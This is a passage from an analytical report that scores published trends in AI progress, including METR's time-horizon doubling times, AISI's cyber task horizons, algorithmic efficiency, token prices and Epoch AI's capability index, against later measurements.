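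The projected 5x rate through 2030 could still be scored if a developer or a well-placed outsider publishes a training compute estimate for a 2026 model. Without such an estimate, it will become impossible to score. The seven-month and nine-month figures for chip sales are no substitute because they measure how much computing power the world buys, not how much any developer uses to train one model.

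## Scoring the doubling time of METR's time horizon

In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth in 2024. Models released over the following year fit the faster rate better. METR's estimates for the strongest of them are too imprecise to determine from any single model which rate is right, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks are too short to measure the best models reliably.

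### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with software tasks that a computer can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them, from picking a shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to projects that take 30 hours. They hired engineers averaging about five years' experience, timed more than 800 attempts, and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts at each task as its length. Researchers estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no human timings.

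An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards failure on very long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%.

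For example, METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 289 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two figures determine the whole fitted curve, with β at about 0.58.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
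| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Because the odds fall this slowly, a small change in performance greatly changes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded five percentage points more often on tasks of around five hours, its horizon would have been about 400 minutes instead of 289.

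Failing a few very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon, because a logistic curve allows for almost no failures on such tasks and the best fit becomes flatter along its whole length to account for them. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, by changing its results on all tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This lowered its 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine.

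METR then fits its trend line to the horizons of models that were at the frontier when released. If METR's engineers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any particular model.

Timing errors that vary with task length change the estimated doubling time. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding tasks, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. Annotators had estimated how long the SWE-bench tasks take, and they underestimated the easiest tasks the most. This lowered the horizons of weaker models and made growth look faster.

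### The doubling times METR has published

| Version | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding paper, 170 tasks | 207 days (166 to 240) | | 143 days, models from 2024 only |
| January 2026, same 170 tasks | 196 days (162 to 223) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 109 days |
| January 2026, 228 tasks | 196 days | 131 days (107 to 161) | 89 days |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Between the first and second rows, METR added the 2025 models but kept the same tasks and method, so the change comes from new data. The doubling time for recent models fell from 143 days to 109. This is the best evidence in the table that AI models really did improve faster, though the 143-day estimate is based on only a few models.

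The third row comes from Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. METR also replaced Vivaria, its in-house software for running the tests, with AISI's Inspect. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because the three oldest models kept their old scores, which fixed the early end of the trend line.

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid. The doubling time fell by about 20%, but that means 26% more doublings each year, 2.8 instead of 2.2.

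METR's tables show that most of the extra growth in the January 2026 revision came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, or 5.7 doublings. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, or 6.5 doublings. GPT-4's lower figure accounts for about 80% of the difference, and Opus 4.5's higher figure accounts for the rest. The new software can't explain GPT-4's lower figure, because METR tested that version on the new tasks with the old software.

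The software may have mattered more for the trend since 2024. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered the horizon of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and that of Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270. This shortens the doubling time between those two models from 113 days to 102. On the new tasks, however, METR ran three models, including GPT-4o, on both Inspect and the earlier software and found only minor differences. It attributes only a small share of the revision to the software.

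The new tasks made estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its central estimate. But METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, down from six.

### A repaired error and a ceiling

In February 2026 METR published an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Aigazine gives the 95% interval as 6 to nearly 98 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the new interval as 5 to 66 hours.

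The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of METR's tasks, so its results mostly determine the upper part of its curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's results mostly determine the lower part, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The error therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made growth look faster than it was. The effect was small for the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Starting from 60 minutes, the uncorrected horizon of 14.5 hours implies a doubling time of 90 days, and the corrected horizon of 12 hours implies 97 days.

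METR had a harder problem with the length of its tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release. On 8 May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The notice was still there in August.

*The Customer Is the Builder (2026)* follows METR's rule and leaves every model with a horizon above 16 hours out of its trend lines. This is sensible because a bad measurement at the end of a line can tilt it a lot, but it also means that no refit on these tasks can show whether growth sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026.

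### Testing the two trends

When the founding paper appeared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had the longest horizon METR had measured. Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later and Opus 4.6 after 346 days. Each trend gives a projection for both:

projected horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

The table uses the paper's two doubling times and the four months that people often quote for the recent trend.

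| Model and tasks | Start | 207 days | 143 days | Four months | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, old tasks | 56 min | 140 min | 210 min | 264 min | 289 min (110 to 1,268) |
| Opus 4.5, new tasks | 60 min | 150 min | 225 min | 283 min | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Opus 4.6, new tasks | 60 min | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours | 7.1 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

On the old tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 is so wide that it contains all three projections. On the new tasks, the slow projection is just below the interval for Opus 4.5 and well below the one for Opus 4.6. The projection from a 143-day doubling time is inside both intervals, though barely for Opus 4.6. All the projections are lower than the central measurements.

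This comparison understates how well the slow trend fits, because it treats the starting value as exact. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tasks is 32 to 106 minutes. If the true figure was 106 minutes, a 207-day doubling time would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5.6 hours, which is inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

A fairer method is to calculate the doubling time between each pair of models, allowing for error in both time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, two independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

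| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to | Implied doubling time | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, old tasks | 115 days | 58 to 347 days |
| Opus 4.5, new tasks | 113 days | 70 to 230 days |
| Opus 4.6, new tasks | 97 days | 56 to 167 days |

The ranges for Opus 4.5 include a doubling time of 207 days on both sets of tasks, but those for Opus 4.6 exclude it. The ranges are probably somewhat too wide, because the errors aren't fully independent. The two models in each comparison faced the same tasks, so a set that is easy for AI raises both horizons. The bottom row also combines a starting value from before the March correction with an Opus 4.6 value from after it, but the correction changed the horizons of weaker models less.

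METR may also have overestimated Opus 4.6, which held the record when it was measured, because record-holders tend to have errors in their favour. Fitting a line to several frontier models released after the paper reduces the influence of any single model. METR's estimates on the new tasks are 121 minutes for o3, 214 minutes for GPT-5, 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, about six hours for GPT-5.2 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6. The line through these five gives a doubling time of about 128 days. Without Opus 4.6, the line through the other four, all from 2025, gives about 156 days.

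Both figures are below 166 days, the fast end of the paper's interval, and the paper's 143 days lies between them. The 156-day figure is weak evidence on its own. Three of the four estimates behind it predate the March correction, and lowering the Opus 4.5 estimate by a tenth would raise the doubling time to about 165 days.

The timing of METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours also counts against the slow trend. A horizon that started at 60 minutes in February 2025 and doubled every 207 days would reach 16 hours in June 2027. METR needed the warning 13 months earlier.

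### How wrong Opus 4.6 would have to be

The next table reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon by the amounts in METR's March 2026 alternative analyses but leaves Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes, which favours the slow trend.

| Version of the estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As published after the correction | 12.0 hours | 97 days |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths, rough estimate | 8.4 hours | 113 days |
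| Alternative curve with the largest reduction | 7.8 hours | 117 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |
| Alternative curve and task lengths together | 5.5 hours | 141 days |
| Errors in task lengths, worst case | 4.8 hours | 153 days |

The fall to 7.2 hours on private tasks shows how much the estimate depends on a handful of tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including five difficult machine-learning research tasks. On four of these five, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Training on the tasks could explain this improvement, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem, which involves improving a program's or model's score on some measure.

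The correction for task lengths addresses a bias that makes horizons look too long. METR found that 80% of its staff's estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. METR's best guess was that the strongest models' horizons should be cut by about 30% to correct for this, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

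None of these changes raises the doubling time to 166 days. Raising it to 207 days would require cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 73%, from about twelve hours to 3.2. Other combinations of errors could also do this, so the result is not certain, but it doesn't depend on the horizon being exactly twelve hours.

### What critics found and how METR replied

Shashwat Goel, whose critique The Decoder cited, objected that METR had few tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most at the end of 2025. The Decoder's summary, that the test "only covers 14 samples", can't refer to the full set of 170 tasks. Goel's objection is fair as a point about precision, because if a model's 50% point falls in a range with few tasks, its horizon depends on the results of those few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

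METR accepted much of this in January 2026. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the founding paper, wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. He thought the important results were the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date it implied for a 167-hour horizon. He gave that date as 2030, although the paper's central estimate was mid-2029.

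His defence of the slope is less convincing than his caution about individual models. According to the same METR note, horizons had increased about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That is a doubling every three and a half months, whereas a doubling every six and a half months would have given a 2.6-fold increase. A week later METR published its estimate of 131 days for the doubling time since 2023.

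Kwa also passed on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR had not timed people on most of the long tasks. If METR systematically overestimated the length of those tasks, it would have overestimated the speed-up in 2025. Such an error matters more over periods with fewer doublings. The time horizon doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes), so correcting a twofold overestimate of o3's horizon would raise the doubling time by less than a tenth. It doubled only 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so the same correction to Opus 4.6's horizon would raise the doubling time from 97 days to 134, which is still closer to the fast trend than to the slow one.

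In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. These are serious objections to reading a twelve-hour horizon as a statement about real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 agents succeeded unaided on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in OpenAI's own research work. Witkin's objections are weaker against the doubling time. If an unrepresentative group of engineers were consistently fast or slow, every horizon would shift by the same factor and the doubling time would not change.

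Lee raised a different doubt after the Opus 4.6 result, which was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. He argued that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." He is right about those two months, and about any claim that the doubling time has fallen below 143 days, since the range for Opus 4.6 reaches 167 days. The evidence against a doubling time of 207 days covers a full year of growth, so one noisy measurement affects it less.

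The outside refit found that four growth curves matched METR's data equally well. This matters more for the next few years than for the past year, because steady and accelerating growth look much the same over the measured range. They differ mainly beyond it, where METR had no reliable measurements.

### Whether a minute means the same thing along the chart

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. All the models shared one spline, so there was plenty of data to fit it.

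The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, the relationship was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

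Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just fitting noise by dividing the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicting results for each group from fits to the other four. Their versions did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the spline and the straight line gave nearly the same curve. The finding therefore casts doubt on the horizons estimated for models from around the time of GPT-4, but it barely affects the test above, which covers horizons of an hour or more.

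Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that METR's method may be measuring ability on its tasks, even where the figure in minutes is wrong. They did not challenge the exponential growth. This gives readers a reason to trust the growth rate more than the horizons in minutes.

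They also checked whether repeated attempts at a task were independent. If so, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so running it eight times on one task adds much less information than running it once on each of eight different tasks. METR allows for this in its intervals by resampling whole tasks as well as attempts.

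### The new tasks of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's update on public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original set and some that are more open-ended. It also reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, while models did worse on work that needs judgement. The article gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but it was seven.

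The update changes the tasks more than the one in January 2026 did, so its doubling time belongs to a new series. Joining that series to the old one requires horizons for the same models on both sets of tasks.

The new tasks are longer, and Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty might not keep rising in a straight line with length beyond the tasks they had studied. If 40-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 20-hour tasks, the horizon will rise sharply when models reach that range. If they are much more difficult, it will stall. Either could look like a change in the pace of AI progress. METR can check for this by plotting the difficulty of the new tasks against their length before it fits a trend.

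### Verdicts

METR's interval for each model serves as the tolerance here, because the trends came without prediction intervals for individual models.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2025 paper, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240) | Missed |
| 2025 paper, doubling every 143 days, from models of 2024 | Held to February 2026 |
| January 2026, doubling every 131 days since 2023 or 89 days since 2024 | Unscorable |
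| Horizon of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2030 (80% interval) | Open |
| Horizon of 167 hours around 2027, if the faster trend continues | Open |

The slow trend narrowly missed as a forecast of growth after March 2025. The range of doubling times from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 just touches 166 days, the edge of the paper's own interval. The slow trend is still a fair description of the average since 2019, but this doesn't test the forecast, because the years before 2025 dominate that average. The verdicts on the slow and fast trends rest on the same few models, so they count as one piece of evidence. Kwa and colleagues published both rates and said they had little confidence in the faster one, which turned out to be the better guide.

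The doubling times from January 2026 can't be scored because METR's tasks reached their 16-hour measurement limit too soon. Starting from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a horizon that doubles every 89 days reaches that limit in April 2026. Opus 4.6 came out before then, but only 73 days after Opus 4.5. Its projected horizon is 9.4 hours with a doubling time of 89 days, 7.8 hours with 131 days and 6.9 hours with 196 days. All three are well inside its measured interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the result can't show which doubling time is right.

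The interval for a 167-hour horizon could turn out to be too late. From twelve hours in February 2026, the horizon needs 3.8 more doublings, which at 143 days each would take until August 2027. Even if the doubling time had immediately returned to 207 days, the horizon would reach 167 hours in April 2028, shortly before the interval opens. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was only five hours, the slower rate gives December 2028, which is inside the interval. To observe the event, METR would have to time people, or estimate their times well, on tasks that take a month.

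## Scoring the rates for cyber tasks, algorithmic efficiency, prices and overall capability

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests ran out of hard tasks in the same month as METR's software tests. AISI's doubling times and Epoch AI's rates for algorithmic efficiency, prices and overall capability all have shorter histories than METR's doubling times. For all four rates, much of the disagreement between published figures comes from what the analyst held fixed and when the trend line starts.

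### Cyber tasks

AISI tests models on narrow cyber tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. It calculates time horizons much as METR does, but at a success rate of 80%, so its horizons are shorter than METR's headline ones. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

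AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably hides some of the growth.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, using a trend line that starts in late 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models (which work through many steps before answering). AISI did not say how much of the change came from new models and how much from the choice of starting date. Three months of growth lengthens a horizon 1.3-fold at the old rate and 1.6-fold at the new one, a difference that would barely move a well-established line. So either the new models were far above the old line, AISI moved the start, or the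 old line was fitted to very few models. AISI acknowledged that its earlier estimates used fewer models than its later ones.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results at the same 80% success rate. This partly confirms the estimate, because the two organisations use different tasks but test many of the same models.

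AISI then wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, nearly seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. A doubling time of eight months would give a horizon of 29 minutes by then, and 4.7 months would give 43. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview did so on all six. AISI can't measure how long either model's horizon is because its longest task is 12 hours. Even a horizon of two hours would be nearly three times the faster projection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have to be far below AISI's trend line to explain such a gap.

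AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Because both models are from the same spring, their results can reveal a jump in time horizons but not the growth rate after it.

The results also depend on which version of a model AISI tested. After AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model. That version was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model attacks from the inside. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. AISI leaves the ranges out of its time horizons because it has only two.

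### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency triples when a better training method reaches the same result with a third of the compute. To estimate a yearly rate, an analyst first has to decide what counts as the same result.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations between 2012 and 2023 on Wikitext and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that test how well a model predicts the next word. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rounds to 2–6x.

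*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimates how fast algorithmic efficiency improves at a fixed point on that scale. Its central estimate is 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x across three families of models. For frontier models, the estimate is about 9x a year, with a range from 3x to 40x.

The move from 3x to 6x is therefore mostly not a correction. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from its main collection of text. Benchmark scores also rise when developers improve later stages, for example by training a model to reason. Part of the increase probably comes from counting those gains, and part may come from faster progress after 2023. We can't tell how much each contributed by comparing the two rates, because they are based on different tests and cover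 different periods.

A hypothetical example shows how the range can get so wide. Suppose ten times as much compute adds 8 points to a model's score, and a new family of models scores 6 points higher than last year's family at the same compute. The old family would have needed 10^(6/8), or 5.6, times as much compute to match it. If the 6-point gap could be off by 4 points in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 18 times. Errors of 4 points are common for older models on Epoch AI's scale.

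Differences between companies add to the uncertainty. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers can differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5x over the period studied. Comparing one company's old models with another's new ones may therefore reflect differences between the companies more than progress over time.

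The gains also depend on model size. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), all the innovations tested make very small training runs, of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, only 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM, an older design for language models. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's models, accounts for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown in which efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. A smooth yearly rate therefore averages a few large jumps and may not match any actual year.

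*The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains from 3x to 60x a year, and points out that regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold based on training compute. How fast they would have to lower it depends on the rate. Over three years, gains of 3x a year cut the compute needed for a given capability 27-fold, and gains of 6x a year cut it 216-fold.

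### Prices

Epoch AI tracks the lowest price per token of any model that reaches a fixed score on a benchmark. It found that these prices fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

Three figures from this work have circulated. Prices fell 40x a year for models that match GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. The median fall across all the scores that Epoch AI tracked was 50x a year, or 200x a year when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards. All three can be correct because they cover different benchmarks or periods, so a reader needs to know the benchmark and period to interpret any one of them.

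The rate at which prices appear to fall depends on the period measured. Suppose a model first reaches some score in January 2024 at $20 per million tokens, a rival matches it a year later at 20 cents, and the price then stays there until January 2026. The price fell at a rate of 100x a year over the first year, but 10x a year over the full two years. High scores tend to give the fastest rates partly because models reached them recently, so their price records are short, and the first model to reach a score is often expensive. In a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier said it was unclear whether the fall in prices would continue.

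Prices also change for reasons other than efficiency. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* is a forum post that sorts models by their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It found that prices fell much less for models with open licences than for all models, and suggests that cheap open models may have forced other companies to cut their prices. Such a cut can happen once without any improvement in the technology, but an analyst who extends the trend assumes it will happen again.

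Outside researchers found a slower fall when they measured the cost of a whole test instead of the price of a token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5–10x a year. Reasoning models help explain the difference because they write many more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer can fall more slowly than the price of a token.

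Epoch AI's newsletter has since used a similar measure. The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that reinforcement learning improves models largely by getting them to produce longer answers, which users pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. According to gu-log's summary of the newsletter, *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), the cost falls 5–10x a year on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems.

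Cheaper and faster chips also account for some of the fall. Excluding hardware improvements, the price of a given score on science questions fell 3.2x a year among open models (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites this figure from Gundlach and colleagues but calls it less than ideal because it covers two benchmarks and a small group of models over a short period.

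A business that plans around the wrong rate will badly misjudge its future costs. If prices fall 5–10x a year, a task that costs $10 today will cost 10 to 40 cents in two years. At 50x a year it will cost 0.4 cents, and at 200x it will cost 0.025 cents.

### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale even if they took different tests. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. At its launch the index combined nearly 40 benchmarks that overlap in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

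expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the larger α.

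Epoch AI estimates the scores of all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. In the table for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In a table from the following summer, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap in both tables, so neither ranking was secure.

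Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. Early in 2026, Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had stopped scoring each setting of a model separately and now used the model's best result. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* list, the index moved to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026. The Bayesian model gives each score a range of plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes the middle 90% of that range.

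Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every version of the index. Because those models came out 13.6 months apart, the index always rises by about 17.7 points a year between them. Epoch AI therefore warns that a slope in points means nothing by itself. Only a change in the slope shows faster or slower progress.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that the best score grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. A later Epoch AI analysis estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The drop from 15 to 14 is not evidence of a slowdown, because the second analysis starts five months later and splits the models by type instead of by date.

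The models released since December 2025 provide a test of both rates. The table extends each rate from GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 points, the highest score on the index that month.

| Model | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 159.0 | 162.5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 160.9 | 166.0 | 166 |

The faster rate matches both models almost exactly. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra on a slightly later version of the index, so its score may be about a point too high for this comparison. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro instead lowers the projections by about one point, and the faster rate still fits much better.

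The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. Epoch AI extended its data back to December 2021 to estimate the earlier rate, but it advises caution with scores from before 2023. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by only 1.4 points. Starting the data at GPT-4 would therefore give a far larger acceleration than 90%.

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, but the first one came out five months after the April 2024 break. Models without reasoning had already gained 5 points between April and September 2024, a rate of about 11 points a year. The date of the break also depends on the assumption that progress changed speed at one moment, and Epoch AI notes that real accelerations might be more gradual.

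In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the claim more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, using only earlier models each time, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate.

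The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed steady progress. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in pace. But the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress in those subjects but weak evidence of it in others.

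Updates from November 2026 point to continued progress but can't yet be compared with the earlier scores. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index by 17 November. Extending the test to them also requires the December 2025 scores from the new Bayesian version. The website Globaia summarised METR's assessment of Anthropic on 5 November and reported an estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't check it against the public version.

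### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025, cyber horizon doubles every 8 months | Missed |
| AISI, February 2026, cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Missed |
| 2024, efficiency gains of about 3x a year | Unscorable |
| 2025, efficiency gains of about 6x a year (1x to 50x) | Unscorable |
| Price per token falls 40x, 50x or 200x a year, if extended past March 2025 | Unscorable |
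| Capability index rises about 15 points a year after April 2024 | Held to September 2026 |
| Capability index rises 14 points a year since September 2024 | Open |
| Capability of 4.4 on the Rosetta Stone scale by October 2028 | Open |

AISI's two rates missed in the same direction on the same two models, so they count as one miss. AISI had called the curve "not a future prediction", so the miss counts mainly against anyone who extended it, as with OpenAI's 2018 rate for training compute.

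The efficiency rates have no outcome to compare them with, because developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods to measure the compute saved. A range from 1x to 50x is also too wide to test. The price rates are easier to test because prices are public. The slower rates of 5–10x a year can't show whether they were right, though, because they measure the cost of running a whole test rather than the price per token. A fair comparison would track the price per token for the same scores after March 2025.

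The 2025 Rosetta Stone paper (Ho et al.), which Google DeepMind funded, found that the best capability score was rising 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67, and extended that trend to October 2028. On the index's current scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points, so the projection implies a score of about 192 by then. At that rate, the best model would have scored about 164 in September 2026, two points below GPT-6 Astra's score.

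## Checking a benchmark trend against real work

METR's doubling times describe how fast AI models improve on METR's own software tasks. Many readers wanted to know instead how much of a programmer's or researcher's job an AI system can take over. Witkin describes people sharing METR's graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. A trend can be accurate for its own tasks and still mislead these readers, so checking it also requires measurements from real work.

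### Naming the quantity readers care about

The judge first writes down, in measurable terms, what readers hoped to learn. For METR's chart, a reasonable measure is the share of tasks of a given length that an AI agent finishes without help when people give it their actual work. The length should be the time those people would need to do the task themselves.

The judge also has to choose a success rate. METR's headline horizons use 50%, but Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that some tasks, where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

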